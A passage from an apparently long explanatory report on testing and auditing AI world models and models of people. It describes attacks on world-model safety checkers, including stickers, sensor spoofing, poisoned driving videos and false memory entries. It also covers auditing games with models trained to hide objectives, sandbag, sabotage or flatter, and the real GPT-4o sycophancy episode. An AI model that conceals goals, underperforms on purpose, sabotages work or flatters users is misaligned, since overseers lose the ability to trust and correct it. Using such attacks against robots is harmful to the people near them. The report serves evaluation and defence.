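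Low regret is reassuring only if the list of plans is good. If every plan on it is dangerous, the robot will do harm even if the model ranks them perfectly, so a reviewer should add safe plans that the planner failed to propose. Tests in a simulator can also miss faults. If the simulator's designers also treated the rug as flat floor, the prediction will match the simulated outcome and both will be wrong. Trials in a real kitchen avoid this problem, but they are slow and some plans are too dangerous to run. Even 100 trials without a spill don't rule out a spill rate of 3%, which would produce such a run about one time in twenty.

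### Testing whether predictions fit together

A model can predict individual steps well and still imply a world that could not exist. Suppose 98% of a robot's recorded trips through a large house follow one of ten routes. A model that has only memorised those routes will predict nearly every turn in a random sample of trips. But it has no floor plan, so it has no basis for predicting the robot's route if someone closes the hall door.

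A coherence test looks for a missing floor plan by comparing predictions with one another. It uses a definition from the theory of automata, in which two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. The reviewer proceeds as follows:

1. Find two histories that end in the same state, such as reaching the bedroom through the hall and reaching it through the living room.
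2. Ask the model what the robot could do next after each. The answers should match.
3. Find two histories that end in different states, and a sequence of moves that is possible after only one of them. A model that allows it after both has confused two places.
4. Force a detour by closing a door or making the robot turn where it usually goes straight on, and repeat the questions.

One test compares a model's predictions after two histories that end in the same state. For a robot in a house, the model might predict a door between the bedroom and the kitchen after one history and a wall there after the other. No floor plan fits both predictions, so the reviewer can tell that at least one is wrong with little outside information. But the reviewer has to be sure that the two histories do end in the same state. A robot that came through a wet hall may have wet wheels, and then the predictions should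 differ. The test also misses errors that the model makes consistently, such as leaving the same door out of every prediction.

Evaluators should score detours separately. If 2% of recorded trips include a detour and the model fails on all of them, it can still handle 98% of trips correctly. But it may fail on every trip when a closed hall makes detours necessary.

Wang and colleagues propose similar checks for models that predict video or physical events. In an action-swap test, the reviewer keeps the starting scene the same and changes only the action, for instance from setting a cup down to letting go of it in mid-air. If the predicted scene hardly changes, the model has learned what usually happens next rather than what the action does. Scoring the model against a recorded video would not reveal this, because the video shows only one action and its result.

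### Inferring a world model from choices

Neither method works directly on a system that outputs no forecasts, such as a single network that turns camera images into a robot's movements. But a reviewer may still be able to infer the system's implicit forecasts from its choices, as economists and statisticians infer people's probabilities from the bets they accept.

Suppose the robot's world model isn't written down anywhere, and the reviewer wants to find out what probability it assigns to the resident being able to open the heavy front door. The robot's task is to help her get outside. The other exit has an automatic door that works on a fraction q of attempts, which the reviewer sets and lets the robot learn. If the robot's only goal is to get her outside, it will lead her to the heavy door when it estimates her chance of opening it to be above q, and to the automatic door when it estimates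 her chance to be below q. The reviewer adjusts q to find where the choice switches, halving the remaining range each time, so seven choices fix the robot's implied estimate to within one percentage point. If the switch comes at 0.90 but she opens the door on only 60% of attempts, the robot's world model overestimates her ability.

This inference holds only if the robot pursues the goal it has been given, knows the value of q, and has no other reason to prefer one exit, such as a shorter walk. The robot must also be competent enough for its choices to depend on the odds. If its policy looks only one step ahead, its choices show nothing about its predictions for later steps. If a robot chooses at random in proportion to how good the options look, as Heitzig and Potham's does, the reviewer has to look for the value of q at which it uses each exit half the time. A hundred repetitions at that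 value would measure the share of runs that use a given exit with a standard error of five percentage points.

A system's choices are worth testing even when it also makes forecasts, because its policy may not rely on those forecasts. Wang and colleagues report an experiment on LingBot-VA, a robot controller that predicts video and actions together. Directly corrupting its internal representation of the future had little effect on its task performance in the setting they tested. Correcting that system's forecasts might therefore change its behaviour very little.

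BadWAM is an attack on models that produce forecasts and actions together. It searches for small changes to the input that alter a robot's actions while leaving its predicted futures nearly the same. By default, it queries the model 17 times each time the robot replans. The attacked robots failed at simulated tasks although their forecasts barely changed, so anyone watching only the forecasts would have had little warning. The experiment did not test whether an independent safety monitor would have caught the bad actions.

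### Adding a missing detail

Every world model leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless. To find one that matters, a reviewer can add the missing distinction and see whether the system chooses differently. Wang and colleagues define a decision-critical error in these terms:

DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M, z, A) ≠ G(M′, z, A), and 0 otherwise

M is the original model, M′ is the altered one, z is the system's representation of the situation, and A is the set of available plans. G lists the facts about the decision that are relevant to safety, such as which plans are feasible, which is safest and which one the system picks.

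Suppose the robot whose world model ignores how heavy a door is looks after several homes. Residents open 95% of light doors at the first attempt but only 30% of heavy ones, and one door in five is heavy. The model therefore predicts a success rate of 82% for every door, which is correct on average. The robot can also prop a door open, which the designers value at 0.78 after a deduction for the draught. Because this is less than 0.82, the robot leaves every door shut.

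The reviewer now has the model distinguish light doors from heavy ones, using the measured success rate for each, and changes nothing else. The robot still leaves light doors shut, but it props heavy ones open, which raises their value from 0.30 to 0.78. The original model was perfectly calibrated across all the homes but badly wrong for the residents who most needed help. Adding the door's colour would not change any of the robot's choices, so the designers could safely leave it out.

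A result of zero applies only to the situations and plans tested. Details can also matter in combination. For example, a wet floor and slippers may each be safe alone but not together. With 20 omitted details, a reviewer has 20 single additions and 190 pairs to test. Residents, carers and incident records can help the reviewer decide which to try first.

Heitzig and Potham's robot needs two test runs, because a single run would mix up the effects of better forecasts and new goals. In the first run, the reviewer keeps the goal set fixed, so any change in behaviour comes from better forecasts. In the second, the reviewer adds the goals that the new detail makes it possible to express. Those goals change the calculation of power even if the forecasts do not.

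World models that learn only what they need to earn reward deserve particular attention because they may leave out details that matter for safety. MuZero, a game-playing program, plans with such a model and saves computation by not reconstructing its observations. A cleaning robot with this kind of model could earn full reward without distinguishing a sleeping cat from a cushion.

### Attacks on sensors, memory and training data

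The faults described so far were accidental. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots and vehicles that plan with world models, with particular attention to world models used as safety checkers. These approve an action if the predicted future contains no accident. An attacker who deceives the checker does not need to tamper with the policy.

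In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone puts a specially designed sticker near a glass door. A robot proposes to move towards an object, and the sticker causes the checker to predict three seconds without an obstacle, so it allows the move. The checker's predictions may follow correctly from its mistaken estimate of the present scene. Liu and colleagues call the result a predictive safety illusion.

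Attackers can also mislead sensors without access to the computer. Wang and colleagues describe a physical experiment in which researchers placed objects near a parked vehicle so that a self-driving system's laser scanner misread the vehicle's recent movements. The system predicted that the parked vehicle would move and changed its own planned route. The trials used real sensor data but ended at the planning stage, so they did not measure a crash rate.

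Attackers can also corrupt a world model through its training data, although this is slower. BadDreamer adds a rider to the opening frames of a driving video and leaves the later frames, which contain no rider, unchanged. A world model trained on such videos learns to leave a visible rider out of its forecast. Researchers then trained a driving component on top of this model using correct steering examples, but it still planned paths that failed to avoid the rider. Liu and colleagues point out that if developers use a poisoned world model to generate training data for other systems, those systems could also be faulty, even though nobody attacked them directly.

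Attackers can target the memory of robots that store maps, preferences and past events. A false entry about where a resident keeps her medicine can redirect the robot without changing its weights, and the entry remains after the attacker has gone. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that testers continue after an attack ends and report how long the system takes to detect the attack and recover. They also recommend adapting attacks to the robot's position, the lighting and the model's uncertainty, since a sticker that has no effect at noon may work at dusk.

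For each attacked run, a reviewer should keep the predicted future, the checker's decision and what actually happened. Liu and colleagues use these records to measure how often the checker approves an action that turns out to be unsafe, and they found no public benchmark that provides them. A report should give this rate both as a share of all approved plans and as a share of all dangerous plans, because the two can differ greatly. Suppose a checker sees 10,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous, and approves all the safe ones. If an attack makes it miss 50 of the dangerous plans, only 0.5% of the plans it approves are unsafe, but it has approved half of the dangerous ones.

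### Formal guarantees

No number of such tests can show that a system has no further faults. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that red-teaming is therefore too weak a basis for trusting AI systems that could cause serious harm. They point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. On their 0-to-10 verification scale, automated red-teaming is at level 4, or level 5 if it also uses the system's internal states, while strong guarantees begin at level 8.

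Their alternative has three parts. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not. As with any formal verification, the proof covers every possibility that the world model allows but no others, so the world model is the natural target for a red team.

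Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide, and for three of the grades they describe a check.

| Level | Kind of world model | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect | Test whether it gives enough credence to particular models made by people, such as those in the scientific literature |
| 3 | One or more models of cause and effect, possibly machine-generated | Human experts in the field audit them fully |
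| 4 | Models of real-world phenomena | Formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |

Each check can leave errors for an adversary to find. A level 2 model might properly weigh every published theory of friction and still omit the resident's rug, which no paper describes. Experts at level 3 can share a blind spot. At level 4, physics alone does not determine whether the resident is wearing slippers. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that it also does not determine facts such as whether a molecule is poisonous to people, which depend on the state of human cells.

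People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to understand, so they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving the system safe for all of them. For example, the set might include a resident walking in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second. If a robot needs 0.4 seconds to stop, she can cover 0.6 metres in that time, so the robot must stay at least that far away, plus its own stopping distance. A red team would then look for behaviour outside the set. If she trips and lurches at 3 metres per second, she covers 1.2 metres and the guarantee no longer applies. Enlarging the set restores the guarantee, but if the set included everything she might do, the robot could never come close enough to hand her a cup.

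Even a small chance of error in the world model weakens a long guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a real-world probability of safety of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. A 99% guarantee would require an ε of about 0.001%. The rate also has to hold for the steps the system takes. If the system plans with the same model, an error rate measured on random recordings could be far too low, for the same reason that the arm kept reaching across the stove.

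Critics may object that the world is too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which their approach at least writes down. They also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last reply is the weakest, because a model good enough for an AI system to plan with could be impossible for any person to audit. Writing the assumptions down is clearly useful in practice, however, because it gives a red team a list to attack.

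For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a simpler backup system that takes over if they do not. A reviewer can test this design by breaking the assumptions one at a time and checking whether the monitors detect each break soon enough for the backup to act.

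## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

A review of the household robot might find 14 faults, but the reviewers would not know whether they had missed one more or a hundred. Planting some faults beforehand gives them an answer key. If the reviewers find 7 of 10 planted faults along with the 14 natural ones, they can estimate the total:

natural faults in all ≈ natural faults found × (faults planted / planted faults found)

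This gives an estimate of 20 natural faults, of which about six remain undetected. The estimate assumes that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If the reviewers were only half as likely to find a natural fault as a planted one, there would be 40 natural faults and they would have missed 26. Ten planted faults are also a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from 35% to 93%.

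In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is.

### A model with 52 false beliefs

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. Researchers at Anthropic taught a language model 52 invented facts about what reward models score highly. According to these, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it is out of place, and to text that gives a country's population in brackets. The researchers trained the model to exploit these supposed biases, and then to hide that it was doing so. To win, a team had to find the aim behind the model's behaviour, so spotting a symptom such as chocolate in a fish soup recipe would not have been enough.

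Four teams investigated the model blind, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team. One technique from the study makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal something when answering as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

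Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. The same teams can't repeat the test because they now know the answer. For further tests, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open copy of the model. They report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the copy withstands black-box red-teaming, in which testers see only inputs and outputs.

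### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Kocher and colleagues tried a method on the open copy that asks the model no questions. Developers usually make a chatbot by fine-tuning an existing language model, and Diff Mining compares the versions before and after. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a token v that might follow a text x, the method calculates

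Δ(v, x) = logit after fine-tuning − logit before fine-tuning

With typical settings, it works as follows:

1. Give both versions the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary web pages, one token at a time.
2. At each of the 30,000 positions, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists and keep the 100 most frequent.

The web pages can be unrelated to the fault. A model trained on false claims about chocolate may assign the word "chocolate" a slightly higher probability everywhere, even where it is still far too unlikely to appear in an answer.

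The resulting tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. The top four were variants of "AI", which reflects the biases' common theme of AI reward models. "Kotlin" came fifth, matching a supposed bias about one feature of Kotlin code, and "chocolate" came eighth. Other texts brought out other biases. Multilingual text produced words for colours, matching a bias about answers in Spanish, and a set of school mathematics problems exposed a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

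Kocher and colleagues had the full list of biases when they matched these tokens to them, so a third is not a detection rate for an auditor without the list. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to check how the model handles Kotlin, but not what bias to expect. In other experiments, they gave tokens from their method to an AI agent that had to identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning. The agent did better with these than with tokens from a rival method, even when up to two-thirds of the training data was unrelated text, which makes the subject harder to detect. They call for more tests in auditing games.

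The method requires the logits of both versions, but not access to weights or internal states. Someone who can only chat with the finished model therefore cannot use it.

### Automated auditors

AI agents can replay a game as often as researchers like, because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents from 2025. The first can chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal states. It solved the game of the 52 biases in only 13% of runs and, among other weaknesses, tended to fix on an early idea. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

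Anthropic found that interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data were key to winning the game. But the researchers had used the same game while developing the agent, so its success rates may not carry over to other models. The agent also loses track of long investigations in ways that people don't, and the tools that help it most may not be the ones that would most help a human team.

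A second agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The third agent looks for any worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but produced many suspicious conversations that a person then had to read.

AuditBench is a larger trial in which Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in models, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and steering conversations towards emotional attachment. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good denials or a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting and two ways of hiding them gives 56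 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. The table gives the average success rate over all the targets.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Runs that found the behaviour |
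|---|---|---|
| None | Inputs and outputs | 35.5% |
| A second model writes passages for the target to continue | Inputs and outputs | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up chats in which the target writes the user's turn | Inputs and outputs | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the opening words of the target's replies | Inputs and outputs | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | Inputs and outputs | 30.9% |
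| Altering the target's internal states to make it more honest | Internal states | 22.3% |

The best tools were therefore black-box, but they require the auditor to control the exact text that goes into the model, which a chat window doesn't allow. Without a second model to write the inputs, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often failed to use them, and it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

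White-box tools, which read or change internal states, helped only with the easier targets. For models trained on documents and on examples of denials, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Where the training had also penalised confessions, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Some tools produced misleading evidence. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. In other cases the agent failed to understand good evidence. For example, when the planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests, an interpretability tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

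These results do not contradict Anthropic's finding that access was key. The AuditBench agent could not search the training data, and it used its tools poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the same tools better.

How the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had been trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. On the hardest type, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat.

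### False alarms

AuditBench allows ten guesses and contains no models without planted faults, so an agent isn't penalized for suspecting everything. In a real review, a false alarm can delay a sound product or lead developers to ignore warnings.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe a game in which a red team prepared five models for auditors to examine. Two models sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities during tests, and three were clean. The red team gave some of the models, including clean ones, odd but harmless habits such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal states.

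The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three clean models and at 25% for one of the two sandbaggers, which they concluded was "the only model that should be deployed". The odd habits had made the clean models look suspicious. The probes flagged the sandbagger that the auditors missed, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

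The auditors then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. The sandbagger they had missed improved sharply after training on a single correct answer, and they put the probability that it was sandbagging at 96%. They also withdrew one false alarm, but lost confidence in their one correct result from the first round and ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that this kind of training restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers. Because it sometimes improved clean models too, it was better for removing sandbagging than for proving it.

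Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a much better result. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and included two models without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the settings Anthropic would use before a real release. One experienced auditor then classified all five models correctly within a two-hour limit.

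The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent to sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid this evidence. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

Five models are too few for a reliable error rate. An auditor who tossed a coin for each model would classify all five correctly 3% of the time, and one or none correctly 19% of the time. The reasons for the results are more informative. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, whereas the team in the sandbagging game set out to defeat the auditors. Treutlein and colleagues describe subtle underperformance, which looks like honest error, as a much harder case.

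Researchers can estimate the rate of false alarms more precisely when an audit looks for statistical patterns, such as a subject on which a model makes more mistakes. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) shuffles the errors among the test questions, so that any pattern the audit reports must be false. Over 50,000 shuffles of one dataset, the audit confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.4% of cases with its looser setting and 3.7% with a stricter one. Tests with a planted real pattern show that the audit's caution also makes it miss weaker patterns. If the model fails on 40% of ordinary questions, it must fail on at least 76% of the questions in the planted group before the audit finds the pattern about 80% of the time.

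### From planted faults to natural ones

Some planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model for one narrow purpose, and they cite evidence that such training changes a small part of a model's internal states in ways that are easy to read. A fault that arises gradually from millions of human comparisons may leave no such trace. Other planted faults are probably harder to find than natural ones, such as a reward model's tendency to overrate long answers, because their designers train the model to deny them.

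Results can also depend on how the researchers planted the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that conclusions about interpretability methods vary strongly and unpredictably with the training recipe. It recommends choosing recipes that keep a model's internal states close to natural ones. The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% in AuditBench shows how large the effect can be. Nobody knows which of AuditBench's four types of model is most like a real one.

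Auditors in auditing games also know more than real reviewers do. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tells its auditing agents that the target may contain a hidden preference, but not what the preference is for. An agent with this hint can go through likely subjects one by one, whereas a reviewer of a new chatbot has to consider every kind of fault and decide when to stop.

The share of models that are faulty also affects how often an audit's flags are correct. Suppose an audit flags 70% of faulty models and 20% of clean ones. In a game where three models in five are faulty, 84% of its flags are correct. If only one real model in twenty has such a fault, 16% are correct, although the audit itself is unchanged. A clean result would then lower the probability of a fault from 5% to about 2%.

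Better controls would help with some of these problems. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five faulty models with a clean one trained on the same user prompts, so that an auditor cannot succeed just by detecting fine-tuning. Researchers can also test a method on natural faults that others have already documented. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did this with an automated search, which recovered known biases and then found new ones, such as a preference for redundant spacing. This is good evidence that the search works on faults that nobody planted, though the number of biases it missed is unknown.

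### Games for models of people and of the world

In all of these games, the planted fault is in a language model, usually in its aims or its conduct towards users, and never in an explicit human-behaviour model or world model. The 52 biases come closest to an exception, since they are false beliefs about what a preference model rewards, but they are spread through the language model's weights. Lambert and colleagues' altered Cartpole model was an explicit world model with a fault, but no blind team had to find the fault.

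A game with explicit parts could test whether auditors identify the faulty part. One candidate is the game in which a robot decides how often to ask a person to confirm her orders, 10% of which are mistaken. One robot estimates her error rate at 1%, so it never asks. A second has the correct error rate, but its objective overvalues speed. If each step of delay keeps only 90% of the value of reaching her goal, instead of 99%, this robot calculates a capability of 0.81 without a confirmation and 0.77 with one, so it never asks either. A third robot estimates the error rate at 2%, which is wrong but harmless, because it still asks once.

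The first two robots behave identically when taking orders, so auditors could not tell them apart just by watching. Auditors would see the difference at once if they could read the robots' settings, but without data on the person they might still approve the first robot or raise a false alarm about the third.

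## What failures in deployed systems show

Deployed systems have faults that nobody planted, and these come to light through complaints, crashes, outside studies and official investigations. This evidence comes from people using a system for their own purposes, often in numbers large enough for rare events to happen. It is incomplete, because the company usually holds the logs and faults that nobody notices go unreported.

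### A chatbot that learned to please

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behaviour, known as sycophancy, as exploiting human evaluators' quirks instead of giving better answers.

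OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account published within days, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that training combines several weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The fault was therefore in the preference model, which gave too much weight to immediate approval.

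Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the two answers tie when

0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

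which gives w = 1/3. Now suppose w starts at 0.15 and each of two changes raises it by 0.10. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead.

The update had done well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence used in the new reward signal. If people rate flattery too highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then looks like an improvement in the test.

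Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none identified sycophancy as the problem. The company had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the model on the strength of favourable metrics despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

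A reviewer could have tested for flattery without any users. For example, the reviewer could have asked the old and new versions to grade the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compared the gap between the two grades in each version. The test would also have been worth repeating with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on, since OpenAI saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse. To find out whether users' approval lasted, OpenAI could have asked them a week later how the advice had turned out.

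OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It was less certain about the cause than about the decision, calling its explanation an early assessment and writing only that each change "may have played a part".

### Preferences inferred from clicks

Recommender systems rarely have explicit ratings like those ChatGPT's users gave, so they mostly infer what people want from their behaviour. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. The ranking worked by the company's own measure, since its randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with tweets in reverse chronological order.

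Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 people in the United States for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). All of them used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which list each came from. Each person rated both lists from the same moment, so differences between users could not explain the results.

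The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the chronological results vary.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
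| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the chronological ones overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the chronological political tweets. If engagement were a good measure of preference, they should have clearly preferred the algorithm's tweets. The fault was the assumption that people want to see whatever they engage with. A test of the algorithm's model of human behaviour could have found nothing wrong, because the algorithm may have predicted engagement very accurately.

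Ratings also have faults. Milli and colleagues took about twenty tweets per user, ranked them by how much the user wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A company that replaced clicks with ratings might therefore make its users happier and their feeds more one-sided.

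The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and some may have tired of answering questions about twenty tweets. The study also covered a single point in time. Most reviewers could still use its method by asking a random sample of users about a few of the items they saw. Reviewers should report the results by topic, because the average in this study was slightly positive even though the result for politics was negative.

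Regulators have since taken up the same problem at TikTok. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks of infinite scrolling, autoplay and its recommendations, according to Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026). The Commission also considered the app's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports.

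A second preliminary finding, in November 2026, concerned the recommendation algorithm. The Commission objected that the more a user interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the "For You" feed recommends. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these problems, but the Commission concluded that the company had neither analysed them properly nor set suitable safeguards. Neither finding is final, and TikTok can contest both. Because TikTok's duty is to assess and reduce risks, such a finding does not measure how much the feed changed anyone's mood.

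Article 37 of the Act also requires each very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors examine whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, including risk assessment and mitigation, and any commitments under codes of conduct. A red team could also test the feed directly by running two groups of new accounts for a week, one watching sad videos to the end and the other skipping them, and recording how quickly the two feeds diverge.

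### People who cross away from a crosswalk

A wrong model of what people will do can cause physical harm within seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road over 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

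The software first classified each object and then gave it a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could use the pedestrian's movement to predict that she would cross, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object with no known direction.

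| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
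| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software limited how hard and how abruptly the car could brake. Within those limits, the car needed about 40 metres to stop from 44 mph. It first detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, but it identified the emergency only at about 22 metres.

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, none of which involved a car hitting a pedestrian. Even if the software had stayed the same, that record would be compatible with hitting a pedestrian as often as once every 17,000 trips.

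The company also had the information it needed to find the fault. Test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered such encounters. A reviewer could have compared the drivers' experience with the software's list of goals and seen that one was missing. The reviewer could then have replayed recorded crossings with small changes, such as a person pushing a bicycle or a pram, and checked whether the predicted path jumped whenever the classification changed.

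After the crash, Uber changed the software to include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals and to keep an object's earlier positions. In the company's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

More recent cars still make wrong predictions about people in traffic. On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, collided with a car in Las Vegas. According to Claims Journal (2025), the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it had predicted that the other car would pull out in front of it, but the driver stopped to let it pass. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the company describes the fault as an "inaccurately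 confident prediction" about vehicles that edge out of a driveway and then stop. The report says the fault could cause a collision only above 40 mph.

Zoox confirmed the speed condition in simulation two days after the crash and found the root cause the next day. This suggests a search in simulation could have found the fault before the crash. Such a search might vary the robotaxi's speed, how far the other car creeps forward and when it stops, which would take only 1,000 runs with ten values of each. But Zoox knew where to look from the crash, while a reviewer beforehand would have had to choose these three quantities from many.

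Self-driving cars also rely on the people who assist them. In January 2026, a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, that had its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's system prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals, the assistant replied "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A reviewer could show assistants recorded scenes and measure how often they answer wrongly. The reviewer could also give the car a deliberately wrong answer to test whether it checks the reply against its own camera data.

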